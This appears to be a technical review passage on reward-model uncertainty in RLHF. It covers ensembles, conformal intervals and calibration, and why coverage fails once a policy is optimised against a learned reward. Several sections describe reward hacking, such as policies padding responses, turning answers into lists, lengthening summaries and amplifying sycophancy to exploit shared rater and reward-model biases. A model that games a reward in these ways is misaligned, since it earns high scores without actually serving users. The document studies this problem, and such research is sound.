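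√(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ is a small constant. Suppose one feature measures padding and λ is 0.01. If no two compared responses differed in padding, the standard deviation is 10 points per unit of padding. After 1,000 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of padding, it is 0.03. The method can therefore detect a feature that raters never had to judge.

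However, swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves H unchanged, so the uncertainty shrinks by the same amount whether the raters judged padding correctly or not. If they liked padding and the model learned a reward of 0.5 points per unit of it, a lower bound two standard deviations below the estimate still rises by 0.44 points per unit. A policy trained on that bound would keep adding padding.

Conformal prediction builds intervals from measured errors. Suppose developers hold back 99 rated responses and want 90 per cent coverage, meaning that the interval contains the rating 90 per cent of the time. They sort the reward model's 99 errors by size and take the 90th smallest, say 1.2 points. The interval for a new response is its predicted score plus or minus 1.2. If the new response comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the coverage is at least 90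 per cent.

This works however bad the reward model is. But the interval covers the rating a rater would give, which may not be the true reward, and the guarantee holds only on average over responses from the same source.

### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles work better when their members have less in common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. They did this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and factually consistent summaries.

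On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, the average accuracy was 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The models agreed much less about which response was best. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue, and RL widened the disagreements.

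The researchers then combined five reward models at a time. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by an ensemble whose members had different pretraining beat the starting policy's on 90 per cent of prompts, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single model. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, PaLM 2, was not trained on those comparisons. Its ratings also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more reward hacking after RL.

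None of the ensembles prevented certain habits, because all their members rewarded them and so disagreement between members did not reveal the problem. In the dialogue data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. RL against the ensemble raised this to about half of the policy's responses, as did RL against three of the ensemble's five members individually. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

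Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree mostly about borderline responses and can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data. They expect dropout to have the same weakness.

Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias that comes from their shared training procedure. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider n reward models drawn at random from those that one training procedure could produce. As n grows, the policy trained on their mean score approaches the policy trained on the procedure's average reward model, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. The ensemble therefore recovers the best policy if that average equals the true reward, but if the average overrates padding, a larger ensemble reproduces the mistake more exactly. The paper includes no ensemble experiments.

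The theorem applies to the mean score, but taking the minimum doesn't help much either. Suppose reward models overrate padding by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of five scores is typically 0.6 points below the average, so it still overrates padding by 2.4 points.

Many experiments can't show this problem. Gao et al., Coste et al. and Wang et al. all used a gold model both to label the comparisons and to define the true reward, so the labels may contain noise but have no systematic bias relative to that reward. Eisenstein et al. used human comparisons and were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste et al.

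### Tests on held-out data

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four ways to estimate uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which cheaply modify all the layers of a model
- dropout in a model trained with DPO
- a Bayesian last layer.

Each method gives a score and an uncertainty u, and its interval is the score plus or minus a multiple of u. The researchers chose this multiple themselves, using 2 for the small networks and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian layer.

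The study measures calibration in two ways. The first, expected calibration error, is the average gap between predicted and observed win rates across groups of comparisons. If a model gives the favoured response a 70 per cent chance in each of 100 comparisons and that response wins 60 of them, the gap for this group is 0.10. The second, bound calibration error, applies to the reward intervals and counts only how far the observed win rate falls outside the limits they imply. If one response's reward lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and another's between 0.5 and 1.5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first response a 50 to 88 per cent chance of winning.

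Extremely wide intervals would have no bound error, so the study also uses a ranking score. It calls a prediction confident if the two intervals don't overlap. Let w be the model's accuracy, C the share of all comparisons on which it is confident and right, and F the share on which it is confident and wrong. The score is

C/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F/((1 − w) + 0.2w).

With w = 0.8, C = 0.4 and F = 0.02, this is 0.42.

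No method was consistently best. The Bayesian layer ranked highest in most settings, but the small networks did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. The size of the language model and its starting point mattered most. Starting from a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs helped a lot, especially for the two methods that freeze the language model. Expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04.

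These figures are encouraging for choosing which comparisons to collect next. They are weaker evidence about coverage, because the ensemble members share a starting point, so mistakes inherited from it may not show up as disagreement. The study also included no RL.

Calibrated win rates are also weak evidence that large differences in reward are accurate. A lead of 5 points implies a 99.3 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 7 points implies 99.9 per cent, so a two-point error barely affects calibration. In RL at β = 1, the same error multiplies the odds of a response by 7.4. Recording how sure raters are could help a little. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training gives a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference the same label.

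In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined a quantile reward model with conformal prediction. They trained the model on ratings of helpfulness (HelpSteer), overall quality (UltraFeedback) and severity of harm (PKU-SafeRLHF), and kept a fifth of each training set for calibration.

They also propose a change to GRPO. It multiplies a response's advantage by

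s²/(s² + nᵢ²),

where nᵢ is the noise implied by the width of the response's interval, and s² is the variance of the group's scores after subtracting the average noise. The method also divides scores by s instead of their full standard deviation. In the paper's example, a verbose response scores 20, a good one scores 8, and the mean of the group of four is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of 1.66 and −0.15. If the noise is 10 for the verbose response and 2 for the other three, the new advantages are 0.38 and −0.20. Training would still favour the verbose response and discourage the good one. This is true for any interval widths, because the weight is always positive and the method subtracts the same mean.

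The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments contain no GRPO training, so the effect on training is unknown. In the experiments, the reward model was more accurate on the half of the responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. On HelpSteer, the model explained 54 per cent of the variation in ratings on that half, compared with 53 per cent for the best rival method and 36 per cent for an ordinary model on a random half. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 98.5, 95.5 and 85.0 per cent. Pan and colleagues leave online training to future work and warn that a severe shift in the responses could make the intervals unreliable.

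*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) tests what happens when a policy relies on such estimates. In best-of-n sampling, choosing the response whose confidence interval had the highest lower end usually gave a higher gold reward than choosing the response with the highest score. But best-of-n stays much closer to the reference policy than RL typically does.

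### Why coverage can fail after optimisation

Optimisation favours responses whose reward is overestimated. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model overrates 5 per cent of responses so badly that their true reward falls below the interval. The chance that the 100 include at least one of these overrated responses is 99.4 per cent. If all the intervals have the same width, the highest-scoring response will then be an overrated one. The interval therefore contains the true reward of a random response 95 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent if the model underrates another 5 per cent as badly, but it contains that of the chosen response less than 1 per cent of the time.

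RL also changes which responses the policy writes, and this can reduce coverage. Suppose the intervals miss the true reward only for responses with a certain feature, which appears in 1 per cent of the reference policy's responses. If RL makes every response have this feature and leaves the policy otherwise unchanged, coverage falls from 99 per cent to zero. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then log 100, or about 4.6. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the gold reward peaked at much larger divergences, of about 27 to 39.

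*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also argues that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because the reward model must be reliable on the responses that optimisation selects. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error under the trained policy using the error on the training data and a factor for how far the policy has moved from that data. This factor can be very large. For example, a root-mean-square error of only 0.1 points on the training data is compatible with an error of 10 points on a response that makes up one in 10,000 of the training examples.

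These arguments show only that coverage can fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions with known answers, using a judge's estimated probability of correctness as the reward. It checked all 25,600 responses in each run against an answer key that the judge hadn't seen. The expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more standard judge, and the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. This is the best evidence here that calibration can persist during RL. But judging whether an answer is correct is a narrower task than judging how good a response is, and the policy was small.

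Calibration can also depend on which model writes the responses. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly written solution will succeed. These models overestimated that chance when weaker language models wrote the solutions, and recalibration largely removed the bias.

*C-GRPO* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage using the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data. When intervals were calibrated on school mathematics with a target of 88 per cent, their coverage stayed well above the bound even on graduate-level science questions. However, this test changed the questions, whereas over-optimisation changes the policy in the direction that exploits the reward model. If a policy goes from padding 0.1 per cent of its responses to padding 96 per cent, the total variation distance is about 0.96, so the bound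 no longer guarantees any coverage.

### A bias common to all raters

More comparisons can't reveal a bias that all the raters share. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for a model in which rater k adds a personal bonus θₖ to any response with some attribute, such as padding. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater's choice between a padded and a plain response depends only on

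r(padded) − r(plain) + θₖ.

Adding a constant to the reward of every padded response and subtracting it from every rater's bonus changes no prediction.

Suppose one rater prefers the padded response 73 per cent of the time, a lead of 1 point, and another prefers it 88 per cent of the time, a lead of 2. The second rater's bonus must be 1 point larger. But padding could raise the true reward by 1 point, with bonuses of 0 and 1, or lower it by 20 points, with bonuses of 21 and 22. Both explanations would fit a million more comparisons equally well. The predictions of an ensemble trained on those comparisons would converge on a single answer, and its uncertainty set would shrink whether or not that answer was right.

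Ferrara and colleagues planted such a bias in a dataset by adding signatures with different kinds of names to the responses and simulating 60 biased raters. DPO raised the share of responses with the favoured kind of name from about half to 96 per cent. Their method, which estimates the bonuses separately, removed 81 to 95 per cent of this shift. With real raters, it removed about half of the extra length that DPO caused. But developers have to name the attribute in advance and decide how common it should be, for instance as common as in the reference policy, because the comparisons don't provide this information.

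Shared biases of this kind are plausible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how a learned reward can come to score agreement highly when raters prefer answers that agree with the user over answers that are true. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether raters' working conditions could shift many of their judgements in the same direction.

Detecting such a bias requires outside information. *Averaging Bias* (2026) proposes a test for raters who should approve a text only if every part is faithful to its source. An accurate language-model judge checks each part separately. If the raters' verdicts follow the average of these checks at least as closely as the strict rule, the raters are probably letting some errors pass.

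### How large should the set be?

The uncertainty set needs to cover the learned reward's errors on responses that the trained policy will write, but developers don't have those responses yet. They could run a pilot study in which a stronger judge, such as an expert with time to check claims, scores a sample of responses.

The sample can come from the reference policy. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each reference response by exp(r/β), so Monteiro Paes and colleagues can calculate its true expected reward without training it:

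average of r\*(y) · exp(r(y)/β), divided by the average of exp(r(y)/β).

Here r is the learned reward, r\* is the judge's score, and both averages are over reference responses. Their tests used the learned reward for both, and such estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, though small values of β needed more.

But a response with a one-in-a-million chance would appear in a sample of 10,000 only 1 per cent of the time, even if the trained policy wrote it constantly. Best-of-n sampling produces more extreme responses, but its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. A KL divergence of 30 would require about 30 trillion samples. A more realistic pilot would run RL briefly and have the judge score responses from several stages of training.

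Correcting a bias that automated judges share may not take many human labels. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 such judges and found that 100 to 400 labels could be enough, even when the judges' preferences were the opposite of the humans'. However, the simulated data fit the statistical model used for the correction, and data from real judges might not.

Developers can also let the set grow as the policy moves away from the reference. Wang and colleagues' regret method does this in proportion to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' curves give some support for proportional growth. For best-of-n, their gold reward was d(a − b·d), where d² is the divergence. If the learned reward rises like a·d, the gap between the two is b·d², which is proportional to the divergence. For RL, the same reasoning gives a gap of b·d·log d, which eventually grows more slowly than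 the divergence. But b depends on the reward model, so developers would still need a pilot to estimate it. An average gap also doesn't limit the error on any particular response.

Guaranteeing coverage for every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy is much harder. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how to widen intervals to maintain coverage for all distributions within a chosen distance of the calibration data. To guarantee 90 per cent coverage for every policy within a divergence of 0.1, the intervals must cover about 98.3 per cent of reference responses. For a divergence of 1, they must cover all but about two in a million, and calibrating them would take hundreds of thousands of ratings.

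If developers know how the policy has changed, they can instead reweight the calibration data to match the new policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the necessary probability ratios are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional problems. Language models provide the probabilities, but for long texts the ratios can differ by factors of billions, so a few examples would carry nearly all the weight. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies similar weights when retraining the reward model every few updates. This improved results on summaries and chatbot responses, but the method reuses the old comparisons, so the reward model can't learn about behaviour that never appeared in them.

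Fresh labels can restore coverage. *Green SARC* (2026) shows this in a different problem, predicting the cost of AI agents' work. Intervals calibrated on short conversations contained the true cost for 98.8 per cent of long ones, instead of the intended 90. Adjusting the intervals after each new outcome brought coverage to 90.0 per cent. Those intervals were too wide, whereas over-optimisation would tend to make them too narrow, but the same adjustment also widens intervals that are too narrow.

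In RLHF, developers could send some of the current policy's responses to raters after every few updates. If coverage were 90 per cent, 100 ratings would be enough to measure it with a standard error of 3 points. The measurement would apply only to the policy that produced those responses. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a paper on control systems, deals with this problem by adding a margin for the next policy, based on a limit to how much the error can change from one policy to the next. Such a limit would be hard to justify for a language model, so frequent small updates are probably safer than a few large ones.

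Who supplies the fresh labels also matters. If the original raters liked padding, they will probably like it again, so intervals calibrated on their new ratings could be narrow and still exclude the true reward.
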